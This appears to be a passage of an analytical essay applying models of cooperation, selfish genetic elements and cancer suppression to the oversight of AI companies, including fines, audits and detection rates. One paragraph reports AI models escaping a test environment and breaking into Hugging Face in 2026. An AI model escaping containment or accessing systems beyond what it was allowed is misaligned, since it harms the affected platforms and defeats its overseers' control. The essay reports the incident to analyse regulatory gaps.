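The value 0.022 is the lowest Bowles considered in a later model (2009). Only one pair of foraging groups reached his original value of 0.076.

With an F of 0.005 and two thirds of output pooled, the largest sacrifice altruists can sustain in groups of 32 drops from 5.3 to 2.0 per cent. Of this, 1.8 percentage points would remain even if the groups did not differ at all, because a cooperator gets back a thirty-second of what it does for its group. In very large groups, the limit is only 0.2 per cent, even though levelling still triples it. Fog's 2026 simulations of human populations support the same conclusion.

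Bowles had already offered some answers to this problem. A gene for altruism could differ more between groups than other genes do if altruists shun defectors or leave together when a group splits. If the founder of a breakaway group recognised his own type only one time in ten and otherwise picked members at random, the new groups would differ as much as random groups of 100, even if the original group was very large. Villages in the Amazon do split along family lines, but there is no direct evidence that people sorted themselves by a gene for altruism. Collins (2012), in *Conflict and social evolution*, quotes Bowles as still believing that migration may not have erased the genetic differences between foraging groups. Langergraber and colleagues also concede that a few isolated populations could have differed much more than the average, and that nobody knows how well modern groups represent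 ancient ones.

Chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring groups about as often as people in traditional societies do, and their groups differ genetically at least as much. War and genetic differences between groups therefore can't by themselves explain why people cooperate so much more. *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals* suggests a possible explanation. If selection favours cooperation only where it is already common, the model allows two species with similar genetic differences between groups to stay at different levels of cooperation. That could explain why the difference lasts, but not how humans first became more cooperative.

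### How common ancient wars were

Bowles reports that violence caused 13 per cent of deaths at seven archaeological sites, and that war caused about 15 per cent in studies of recent foragers. He calls the extent of early warfare a matter of debate. He has little archaeological evidence from the period he models, roughly 150,000 to 10,000 years ago, because five of the seven sites date from after 4500 BC. One of the two older sites, a burial ground in Nubia, may be exceptional because nearly half the skeletons there showed signs of violent death.

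Burials also rarely reveal whether a killer came from another group or from the victim's own, but many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, so the true death rate may have been higher. Climate gives indirect support, since average temperatures sometimes changed by as much as 8 degrees within two centuries, which could have driven hungry bands into one another's territory. Populations also grew very slowly over this period, although foragers can increase by 2 per cent a year, so something must have killed many people from time to time. It need not have been war, though Bowles's model also counts disasters that cooperative groups survive better.

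### Norms that differ more than genes

If a learned norm spreads rather than a gene, the relevant F is the share of cultural variation that lies between groups. Conformity can keep this share high despite migration. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath used surveys of values to show that neighbouring countries differ far more in culture than in genes. However, countries are very different from foraging bands, and governments and schools help make their citizens alike.

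In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) measured cultural F in a setting closer to the one in the models. They interviewed herders from the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four peoples of northern Kenya who compete for pasture and raid one another's cattle. Across 49 norms, F between these peoples ranged from 0.087 to 0.215, whereas the highest genetic F in a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002. In the example with two groups of ten, cooperation needed an F of 0.20 without sharing and 0.11 with half of output shared, so levelling could determine the outcome over much of the Kenyan range.

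Cultural F was only 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same ethnic group, so competition between cultural groups should favour norms of helping one's ethnic group more than norms of helping one's clan. To test this, Handley and Mathew asked the herders about 16 imagined situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger. The herders were less willing to cooperate with strangers from more culturally distant groups, and the predicted chance that they would endorse cooperating fell by nearly half as F rose from 0.05 to 0.15.

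This fits the theory, but cultural and geographic distance were so closely correlated (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate, though Handley and Mathew found that culture predicted cooperation when they included both. People also reported what they thought was right, which may differ from what they do. The Rendille were an exception, since they were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, probably because they depend on the Samburu, who are stronger, for protection.

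A high cultural F does not support Bowles's original argument, which was about genes. A norm spreads when people keep it and others copy it, which can happen without anyone dying. But culture can also change which genes do well. In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, simulated people first evolved a greater capacity to internalise norms. Groups then came to differ strongly in behaviour while remaining genetically similar, and cooperation rose sharply.

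### Who makes people share

Levelling requires someone to confront the hunter who hides meat or the man who takes a second wife. The rest of the band benefits without taking the risk, so the problem of second-order free riding arises again. Langergraber and colleagues note that, according to some critics, levelling may depend on the altruism it is supposed to explain. They add that Bowles's 2009 model left levelling out. The anthropologist Robert Boyd made a milder version of the point in a commentary quoted by Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*. He thought it fair to use levelling to explain why altruism lasts, but questioned whether it could explain how altruism began.

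Bowles treats sharing as a convention that each member does better by following as long as the others do, for instance because they shun anyone who breaks it. This explains why people obey the rule but not why anyone shuns those who break it. The simulations leave this problem out because the whole group bears the burden of sharing, so no member can benefit from the rule while leaving others to enforce it. They therefore probably make sharing look easier to establish than it was.

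Enforcement may nevertheless have demanded little of each person. When twenty people laugh at a boastful hunter, each risks very little. In Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model of coordinated punishment, punishers can spread even when rare because they act together. Among the Turkana, a warrior who shows cowardice on a raid faces a beating and a fine from his whole age group. Sharing could also have begun within families, where kinship favours it, and spread to a few unrelated neighbours before it became a general rule.

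Some levelling may not need enforcers. A family that kills a giraffe can't eat it all before it spoils, so they lose little by giving most of it away. Langergraber and colleagues suggest that if such limits on hoarding made human reproduction more equal than chimpanzee reproduction, levelling could have come before altruism. Testing this requires data on how unequally chimpanzees reproduce over their whole lives, and because chimpanzees live so long, nobody had enough data in 2011.

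## Arms races between selfish elements and their suppressors, including cancer

When a conflict mediator evolves, selection favours the defectors it fails to stop, much as a rule that makes hunters share their meat gives them a reason to hide some of it. In Frank's model, policing can even make members more competitive. Genomes provide some of the best evidence of these arms races, since DNA preserves traces of earlier suppressors and their targets.

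### Genes that enter more than half of the sperm

A meiotic driver is a gene that enters more than half of a carrier's eggs or sperm. In male fruit flies with one copy of a driver called *Segregation Distorter*, sperm that carry the ordinary version of the same chromosome fail to mature. *The roles of gene duplications in the dynamics of evolutionary conflicts* describes the driver as a partial copy of a gene that helps to move molecules in and out of the cell nucleus. The sperm that fail carry a long stretch of repeated DNA, while sperm with the driver survive because their chromosome has only a short stretch. Biologists don't yet understand how the partial copy stops the other sperm from maturing.

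Suppose a driver enters 70 per cent of a carrier's gametes (eggs or sperm) but reduces the carrier's number of offspring by 20 per cent. For every 100 offspring a non-carrier has, a carrier has 80, and 56 of them inherit the driver. An ordinary gene with no effect on the number of offspring would be passed to 50. The driver therefore becomes about 12 per cent more common each generation while it is rare, even though its carriers have fewer offspring.

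In general, if a driver enters (1 + t)/2 of the gametes and reduces offspring by a fraction c, it spreads from rarity when

(1 − c)(1 + t) > 1.

In the example t is 0.4, so the driver could spread even if it reduced its carriers' number of offspring by 28 per cent. A driver that enters every gamete could spread even if it reduced that number by almost half. If one copy does as much harm as two, the driver in the example rises from 1 per cent of gene copies to more than 90 per cent in about 40 generations. The average animal then has about 20 per cent fewer offspring than before.

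Genes on other chromosomes enter half of the gametes with or without the driver. If the driver cuts the carrier's offspring from 100 to 80, each of these genes reaches 40 offspring instead of 50. A mutation on one of these chromosomes that silences the driver can therefore spread if it does less harm than the driver.

Some suppressors also benefit the alternative version of the same gene. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* contrasts the fruit fly gene *Nmy* with a suppressor in yeast. *Nmy* stops a driver in all of a carrier's sperm, including the half that do not inherit *Nmy*. The yeast suppressor protects only the spores that inherit it, so it gains an advantage over the alternative version as well as helping its host.

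### Why strong distortion is easier to suppress

In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (2019), Thomas Scott and Stuart West use Leigh's idea of a parliament of genes to work out when suppressors spread. They model elements that gain by distorting a trait of their carrier. For example, some X chromosomes kill sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so their carriers father mostly daughters. Such an element keeps doing harm even after the whole population carries it.

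Suppose that everyone carries the distorter and a rare suppressor appears. Animals without the suppressor keep a fraction 1 − c of their offspring. Those with it keep 1 minus the cost of suppression. The suppressor's share therefore changes each generation by the factor

(1 − cost of suppression)/(1 − c),

and it spreads whenever it costs less than the distortion. The table uses one of Scott and West's settings, in which c is half of t and suppression costs 10 per cent of offspring.

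| Gametes with the distorter | Offspring lost to distortion | Change in a rare suppressor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | −5% |
| 60% | 10% | none |
| 70% | 20% | +12.5% |
| 80% | 30% | +29% |
| 90% | 40% | +50% |

Strong distorters usually disappear soonest because suppressing them brings the largest benefit. A distorter that enters 55 per cent of gametes can persist, since stopping it would do more harm than leaving it alone. Real suppression probably reduces offspring by much less than 10 per cent. *Nmy*, for example, destroys the RNA copies that a cell makes of the driver, which should take little energy. If suppression reduced offspring by 1 per cent, only distorters that reduce offspring by less than that would escape it.

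Once the suppressor is common, the distorter loses its transmission advantage. If the suppressor acts only in animals with the distorter, suppression still lowers those animals' fitness, so the distorter dies out. If the suppressor is always active, it lowers the fitness of all animals, and the silenced distorter can remain in the population.

Distorters also compete with one another. In the setting used for the table, a mutant that distorts more always outcompetes its weaker parent. An element that began at 55 per cent would evolve past 60 per cent, which would trigger its suppression. Weak distortion lasts only if stronger mutants don't arise, or if their extra harm outweighs their extra transmission before suppression becomes worthwhile.

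The model so far assumes that a suitable suppressor soon appears. Scott and West then let distorters and suppressors arise by mutation. Let θ be the share of genes that would benefit from a particular distortion, which Leigh called a cabal. Only these genes produce distorters, and only the rest produce suppressors. If both kinds of mutation are equally common per gene, the average wait for a new distorter is proportional to 1/θ, and the wait for its suppressor is proportional to 1/(1 − θ). Dividing the second by the first gives the fraction of time that a distorter goes unsuppressed,

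θ/(1 − θ),

as long as genes spread quickly compared with these waits. Genome size and the overall mutation rate cancel out. In women, the genes that would benefit from a surplus of daughters, on the X chromosomes and outside the nucleus, make up about 4 per cent of the total. By this formula, such a distorter would be free of suppression about 4 per cent of the time.

Fruit flies provide some support. In *Drosophila simulans*, populations with stronger sex-ratio distorters also have stronger suppression, and laboratory populations with a driving X chromosome evolved suppressors. Crosses between fruit fly species sometimes produce skewed sex ratios because they separate old distorters from the genes that suppressed them.

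Scott and West leave out drivers such as *Segregation Distorter*, which gain by killing rival sperm rather than by changing a trait. Suppressors can act against these drivers too. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 fruit fly strains from one natural population. A strain could resist the driver by losing the repeated DNA that makes its sperm vulnerable, but the widespread defence was suppressors elsewhere in the genome. Suppressors do not always eliminate drivers, however. *Ancient gene drives* points out that some drivers have stayed at stable frequencies for perhaps hundreds of thousands of years, although theory usually predicts that they will either take over or disappear.

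### Zinc-finger proteins against mobile DNA

Mobile DNA copies itself into new places in the genome, where it can damage genes. Mammals silence much of it with zinc-finger proteins. Bruno (2026) explains in *From Defenders to Hosts* that each "finger" typically recognises about three letters of DNA, so a protein with a dozen or more fingers can bind to one particular sequence. Most of these proteins then recruit other proteins that pack the DNA tightly and switch it off.

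Jacobs, Greenberg and colleagues (2014), in *An evolutionary arms race between KRAB zinc-finger genes ZNF91/93 and SVA/L1 retrotransposons*, reconstructed two such races in the ancestors of humans, one of them between the protein ZNF93 and a mobile element called L1. Between about 18 and 12 million years ago, ZNF93 changed in ways that probably let it silence L1. About 12.5 million years ago, a form of L1 spread that had lost 129 DNA letters, including the site where ZNF93 binds. The L1 elements still active in people also lack these letters.

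Researchers restored the missing DNA sequence to a modern human L1 and measured how often the element copied itself in cultured cells. Without ZNF93, the restored element copied itself about 1.8 times as often as the normal one, though with a large margin of error. With ZNF93, it copied itself at only 24 per cent of the normal rate. Inserting a scrambled version of the sequence had neither effect. L1 therefore seems to have lost a useful piece of DNA, but the loss benefited L1 because it removed ZNF93's target.

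The other race involved ZNF91 and a younger element called SVA. ZNF91 gained seven zinc fingers between 8 and 12 million years ago. In a test of how strongly SVA switches on a neighbouring gene, the human protein cut the activity to 16 per cent. A reconstructed ancestral protein that predates most of these changes cut the activity only to about 80 per cent, and the macaque version had no effect.

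Jacobs and colleagues also studied mouse cells that contained human chromosome 11 but none of the zinc-finger proteins that evolved in primates. In these cells, 93 per cent of the youngest L1 elements and 51 per cent of the SVA elements on the human chromosome became active. Adding ZNF91 silenced the SVA elements again but not the L1 elements, so suppression is necessary to keep these elements inactive, and it is specific.

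Even so, SVA continues to spread in people. *Mini-heterochromatin domains constrain the cis-regulatory impact of SVA transposons* suggests that ZNF91 may even help it spread, by limiting the effect of new copies on nearby genes. Selection is less likely to remove copies that do no harm. Bruno adds that many zinc-finger proteins bind to elements that can no longer move, which an arms race alone doesn't explain. Some of these proteins probably persist because they now help to regulate the animal's own genes.

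### Cancer inside the body

Tumour cells are also defectors that escape control, but their arms race starts afresh in each body because their mutations die with the animal, except in rare contagious cancers. A selfish genetic element that escapes suppression, by contrast, passes that escape on to its descendants. Animals also pass their defences against cancer to their young.

Inside the body, though, selection favours the tumour. Many tissues replace their cells from a pool of stem cells, which stays the same size if each daughter of a dividing stem cell has a 50 per cent chance of remaining a stem cell. If a mutation raises that chance to 51 per cent, the mutant's line grows by an average of 2 per cent per round of division, or about 20,000-fold in 500 rounds. A clone of 20,000 cells is 20,000 times as likely as a single cell to pick up the next mutation. Most cancers need several mutations,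 and *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of one to ten in humans and four in dogs.

*Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023) lists several of the body's defences against cancer cells. A cell with damaged DNA can stop dividing while it makes repairs, or it can kill itself. Immune cells attack abnormal cells. The caps on the ends of chromosomes shorten as cells divide, which limits how many times a line of cells can divide. These defences are conflict mediators because each reduces what a mutant cell gains from multiplying, and cancer develops when they fail.

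Most of these defences become less effective with age. Selection to keep them working also weakens, because a cancer that strikes late has little effect on how many offspring an animal has. Suppose a mutation prevents a fatal cancer that would kill one animal in ten. The mutation raises the average number of offspring by 11 per cent if the cancer strikes before breeding begins, but by only 1 per cent if it strikes when animals have already had 90 per cent of their young. If the mutation also reduced fertility by 2 per cent, it would spread in the first case but not in the second. After the last offspring the gain is zero, unless old animals still help their relatives.

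Old age can't be the whole explanation, because in most of the species that Compton and colleagues studied, the great majority of animals with tumours died before reaching their species' average lifespan. But these animals were captive, and captivity may itself promote tumours.

### Whether large animals get more cancer

If every cell had the same chance of turning cancerous, large, long-lived animals should get far more cancer than small, short-lived ones. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long. By the simplest calculation, humans should get 30,000 times as many cancers, but they do not. This became known as Peto's paradox.

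Within a species, larger individuals do seem to get more cancer. This is true of taller people, and *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that, of the causes of death studied in dogs, only cancer had a rate that rose with breed weight. Between species, selection has had far longer to improve defences against cancer. The same paper notes that mammals differ 40,000-fold in body mass but only threefold in the number of mutations their body cells accumulate.

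Elephants are the best-known example. The gene *TP53* makes cells with damaged DNA stop dividing or kill themselves. *Divergent evolution of hepatocellular carcinoma genomes in chimpanzees and humans* counts 19 extra copies of it in the elephant genome, and *Mechanistic Insights into Wildlife Cancer and Conservation Strategies* says that these copies strengthen the response. But Compton and colleagues exposed cells from 15 species to radiation or a cancer drug and found no significant link between the cells' response and how often the species got tumours. The mechanism may therefore be real in elephants but not explain why tumour rates differ between animals in general.

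Early surveys found no increase in cancer with body size. *Lifetime cancer prevalence and life history traits in mammals* covered 852 necropsies (animal autopsies) from 37 mammal species, and *Cancer risk across mammals* later covered cancer deaths in 191 species. Compton and colleagues then assembled 16,049 necropsies from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, and found that larger species had more tumours. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 263 of these species in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* and found that larger ones also had more malignant tumours.

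| Data | Analysis | As body size increases |
|---|---|---|
| 37 mammal species | Dujon and colleagues | no clear change in tumours |
| 191 mammal species | Dujon and colleagues | slightly fewer deaths from cancer |
| 292 vertebrate species | Compton and colleagues | more tumours |
| 263 vertebrate species | Butler and colleagues | more tumours, including malignant ones |

The analyses disagree partly because some count tumours and others count deaths from cancer. Many tumours are benign, and an animal with a malignant one may die of something else first. A tumour may also have to grow larger to kill a large animal, and zoos may take better care of elephants than of mice. Tumours could therefore become more common with body size while deaths from cancer became rarer.

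Small samples are another problem. If 10 per cent of a species gets cancer, 20 necropsies still have a one-in-eight chance of finding none. The two largest data sets had a median of only about 40 necropsies per mammal species. When Dujon and colleagues simulated different numbers of necropsies, the link between size and malignant tumours was significant in 42 of 50 runs for mammals, but in only 8 to 12 of 50 for birds, depending on the data set.

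The results also depend on the statistical method. Compton and colleagues analysed the percentage of animals with tumours in each species and found no significant link between size and malignant tumours until they accounted for pregnancy length. Larger animals tend to have longer pregnancies, which are associated with fewer tumours, so the two effects partly mask each other. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), the published version, reports the same pattern. Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of tumours. They argue that percentages can underestimate cancer in relation to body size when species vary widely. They add that a percentage doesn't evolve in the way the usual models assume, because it also depends on how many animals were examined. Dujon and colleagues also modelled counts, but they analysed each class of animals separately, which left fewer species in each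 analysis.

Much of the disagreement is about what Peto's paradox means. Butler and colleagues take it to mean that size and cancer are unrelated, and conclude that it is false. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto's puzzle was why large animals get so much less cancer than their number of cells predicts. The size of the effect supports their reading. In the 2023 analysis, a tenfold increase in weight added about 2 percentage points to the share of animals with tumours. In a species 100,000 times as heavy as a mouse, the share would therefore be about 10 points higher, which is far less than a 100,000-fold increase.

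Butler and colleagues agree that large species have better defences than their size alone would suggest. They estimate that the Asian elephant gets malignant tumours about as often as they would expect in an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. That makes it better protected than average but not exceptional. This estimate is uncertain because *Paradoxical indeed* cites two figures for the share of Asian elephants with malignant tumours, 0.4 and 14.6 per cent. Large animals probably get slightly more cancer, but the data are too limited to show how much their defences prevent.

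### Three ways suppression fails

Suppression can fail because the target evades it, because it does more harm than it prevents, or because selection stops maintaining it. These failures can look alike but have different remedies.

When a target evades suppression, the suppressor still works against older versions of it. For example, ZNF93 can't silence a modern L1 element, but it can silence one whose old DNA letters have been restored. *The evolutionary entanglement of flipons with zinc fingers and retroelements* reports that some mobile elements have escaped by changing a single letter. A new or modified suppressor can then restore control until the target changes again.

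A suppressor's target can persist without changing if suppression would reduce reproduction more than the target does. The distorter that enters 55 per cent of gametes persists because suppressing it would lose more offspring than it would save. Defences against cancer also use energy that an animal could use to reproduce, so selection may not eliminate cancer, even in young animals. A suppressor that detects its target better would not help in these cases unless it also reduced reproduction less.

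A once-beneficial suppressor decays when selection for it weakens. Suppose an always-active suppressor reduces the number of offspring by 0.1 per cent but prevents a 20 per cent loss in animals with a distorter. Selection favours the suppressor only while more than one animal in 200 carries the distorter. A suppressor that makes the distorter rarer than this can therefore be lost, much as the switch in the bacterial mats decayed once few lineages died. *Spotting the enemy within* describes many broken zinc-finger genes in vertebrate genomes, which probably became useless after mutations had disabled their targets.

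Loss of this kind can take a long time. *Paradoxical indeed* suggests that small species with large ancestors may keep strong cancer defences for a while after they shrink, and *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* explores the idea for birds. If a lineage became large again before losing these defences, they would still work and would not have to evolve anew.

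## Which model parameters have counterparts in the oversight of AI firms

AI companies face a version of the herders' problem. A company can gain on its rivals by cutting safety tests and releasing an AI model sooner, while the other companies and the public bear part of the risk. Laws, audits and industry pacts that reduce this gain would be conflict mediators. To apply the formal models to these mediators, we must match each parameter to something in the industry, and the match depends on what counts as a member and what counts as a group.

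### Two ways to choose the units

The models' members can represent companies, with a jurisdiction or an industry pact as the group, or teams, with their company as the group. One such pact is the voluntary accord on AI safety that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026. The six are five developers of AI models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

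| | Companies in a pact | Teams in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Defection | releasing a model without proper tests | hiding a fault to meet a deadline |
| Police | rivals, regulators, outside auditors | managers, internal auditors |
| Success of the group | fewer accidents, more public trust | profit and growth |
| Competition between groups | between pacts or jurisdictions | between companies |

The choice of column can reverse the conclusion. If all the teams in a company work together to release an untested model early, the teams are cooperators in the right-hand column, but the company is a defector in the left-hand one. Competition between companies is selection between groups in the right-hand column and selection within a group in the left-hand one. A mediator that helps a company's teams cooperate can therefore worsen the conflict between companies.

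The next table treats companies as the members.

| Parameter | Candidate measure | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of penalty | maximum fine | $1 million per violation in California, 3 per cent of turnover in the EU | measured |
| Gain from defecting | extra profit from an earlier release | company accounts, which don't isolate it | measurable in principle |
| Chance of detection | share of faults that audits find | single cases, no rate | measurable in principle |
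| Effort and cost of policing | staff, budgets, audit fees | 36 staff in the EU's evaluation unit | measurable in principle |
| Sharing of gains | stakes that companies hold in one another | ownership records | measurable in principle |
| Size of groups | companies under one set of rules | five developers in the accord | measured |
| Number of groups | separate sets of rules | several, but for the same companies | no clear counterpart |
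| Competition between groups | rate at which successful rules replace others | states copy laws before knowing the results | no clear counterpart |
| Migration | share of AI use that relies on outside models | foreign models are available to download | measurable in principle |
| Mutation | random lapses in safety practice | published changes, which are deliberate | no clear counterpart |
| Relatedness | 1/n, or a slope across many pacts | too few separate pacts | no clear counterpart |
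| Heritability | how well this year's practices predict next year's | published safety frameworks | measurable in principle |

Most parameters of within-group selection have a counterpart, while most parameters of between-group selection do not.

### Penalties and the gain from defecting

California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier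 AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the maximum for providers of general-purpose models has been 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, which is set at 10 per cent only for illustration. The table shows how long a company with annual revenue of 10 billion (dollars or euros) takes to earn each amount.

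| | Maximum fine | Time to earn the fine | Time to earn the expected penalty at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | 1 million | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation | 3 million | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| EU | 300 million | 11 days | 26 hours |

Suppose skipping a test brings a release forward by a week, and this lead is worth 1 per cent of a week's revenue, or 1.9 million. The gain is then 19 times the expected penalty in California but about a sixteenth of the expected penalty in the EU. Researchers could estimate the real gain by comparing companies' revenue after early and late releases, though many other things affect revenue. A company can also lose more than the fine, since the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market.

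Both American maximum penalties were once ten times as high. A California Assembly analysis lists the cut from $10 million among the changes to SB 53 before it passed, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a cut from $10 million and $30 million in New York. After a tenfold cut, the expected penalty stays the same only if the chance of detection rises tenfold, which is impossible if it was already above 10 per cent.

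SB 53 also punishes a narrower range of conduct than defection in the models. A company breaks the law if it misleads the public about catastrophic risks, fails to publish or report required information, or violates its own framework. It can legally relax the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Shared ownership would reduce the gain from defecting the way food sharing does. A developer that owns a tenth of a rival loses a tenth of any profit it takes from that rival. Inside a company, the counterpart of τ is the share of a team's pay that depends on the results of the whole company.

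### The chance of detection

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

The incident also fell outside California's SB 53, as Pho (2026) explains in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law defines critical safety incidents mainly by their results, such as deaths, injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage, so companies don't have to report most break-ins that hurt nobody. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had earlier opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it.

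Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York. In both states, this period begins only when the developer knows or has reason to believe that an incident has happened, so the deadlines speed up reports but don't help detect incidents a company has missed. From January 2027, California will publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed. A detection rate can't be calculated from these totals alone because they won't include unreported incidents.

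The documents that companies publish about their risks may also leave out evidence. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Outside evaluators can find more with access to internal data, but a single assessment isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

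Two independent audits of the same company could provide an estimate of the share of faults that an auditor detects. Suppose that one auditor finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 5 faults are on both lists. The first auditor found 5 of the second's 15, so it probably finds about a third of all faults. That suggests a total of 60, half of which neither auditor found. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. It overestimates detection if both auditors tend to find the same easy faults, and it requires companies to let two teams in.

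### The effort and cost of policing

The EU unit that evaluates AI models has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). On 24 August, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). California has chosen to involve private organisations too, becoming the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to set up a framework for independent audits of AI (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

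We can't convert staff numbers into Frank's a, which is the share of a group's resources that policing brings under fair division. His c is even harder to find, because it is the fitness that police lose relative to the members they compete with, and a government inspector doesn't compete with AI companies. A government is more like the pea plant that sanctions its bacteria, and like the plant, it may be unable to cut off a partner if it relies on a few developers.

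Specialised police need a reason to do their job. In *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023) modelled a society of producers, who can cooperate or defect, and enforcers, who tax the producers and can punish them. Enforcers can also attack one another to take tax revenue. Cooperation can be stable if enforcers keep track of one another's conduct and attack those who let defectors go unpunished. But the game always has another equilibrium, in which all producers defect and enforcers never punish them.

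In the team's simulations, cooperation dominated when it brought a partner a benefit of 4 at a cost of 1. Defection dominated when the benefit was 3 and the cost 2, the costs of information and punishment were higher, and fights between enforcers did less damage. AI auditors don't attack one another, but someone still has to check them. A state could repeat a random sample of audits and bar auditors that had missed obvious faults. The chance that a careless auditor gets caught would then be another parameter to measure.

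### Groups that share the same members

In most of the models, each member belongs to one group at a time, but a large AI company operates in many jurisdictions at once. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts laws in California, New York and Illinois on the most powerful AI models. A developer that operates in all three states must follow all three states' laws, and the EU's rules too if it sells there. If California's law makes the developer's AI models safer, New Yorkers get the same models. Jurisdictions therefore differ little in how safe their AI companies are, so F is close to zero and the number of jurisdictions can't stand in for m in Traulsen and Nowak's threshold.

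When states copy one another's laws, the process resembles the reproduction of groups, but copying a law before its results are known makes groups more alike, as migration does. *Trust but Verify* credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act less than three months after California enacted SB 53, too soon to know whether the Californian law worked. Later amendments brought New York's definitions and fines closer to California's.

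A federal law could leave the United States with a single set of rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. The dispute was still open in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) described EPIC's opposition. A single set of rules would correspond to a single group in the model, which makes the between-group part of the Price equation zero. A federal law could still deter defection, because a large enough expected fine does so whatever the value of F, as a fine of more than 0.4 did in the two groups of ten.

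The closest counterpart of migration is the use of models from outside a jurisdiction. An American company might build its product on a Chinese model that anyone can download. The migration rate d would be the share of AI use in the jurisdiction that relies on outside models, which a survey could measure. New York's law applies to models that operate in the state, even if they were developed elsewhere, but it may be hard to fine a foreign developer that only offers a download.

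The frameworks that companies publish under SB 53 could help researchers measure heritability. Researchers could score each framework every year and calculate how well one year's score predicts the next. This would measure persistence, which is not quite the same as heritability because companies do not have generations. Published changes to the frameworks would also show how often companies drop a safeguard. However, this count would mix mutation with selection, because mutations in the models happen at random, whereas a company may drop a safeguard because its rivals have done so.

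### Five companies that police one another

Trump said of the companies in the accord, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Frank's model seems to fit this case well. For five unrelated companies, r is 0.2, so his rule favours policing if c is below 0.8.

Suppose c is 0.25, one of the five companies polices fully, and profit takes the place of fitness. Profit is scaled so that each company could earn at most 1 if competition destroyed nothing.

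| | The company that polices | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without policing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Profit with policing | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Share of the industry's profit without policing | 20% | 20% |
| Share of the industry's profit with policing | 16% | 21% |

In Frank's model, this company's behaviour would spread because members of all the other groups still earn only 0.20. But a single pact has no other groups, and the company that polices earns less than any of its rivals. If companies copy whoever earns most, policing disappears. Relatedness is also zero here rather than 0.2, because the slope that defines it is zero when everyone is in the same group.

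The rule can still apply if each company tries to increase its own profit and doesn't care that its rivals gain more. This is an assumption about how companies decide, not about selection. It seems doubtful in a race, where investors watch who is ahead.

The figure of 0.8 also depends on how destructive competition already is. Frank assumes that competitiveness has settled at 1 − r, which means that the five companies have already lost 80 per cent of what they could earn. For any other competitiveness z, his formula favours a little policing when

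c < rz/(1 − z).

The limit on c is 0.2 if competition destroys half of potential profits, and about 0.02 if it destroys a tenth. Applying the rule to AI companies therefore requires first estimating what share of their potential profits they lose by competing with each other.

Two further assumptions of the model don't hold for AI companies. Policing in the model divides the group's resources fairly, whereas a safety audit only removes one way of winning customers and doesn't divide them among companies. The model also assumes that if one company in five polices fully, it controls a fifth of the competition, but a real company can't inspect a rival without the rival's consent. Most developers would probably refuse because they have trade secrets to protect.

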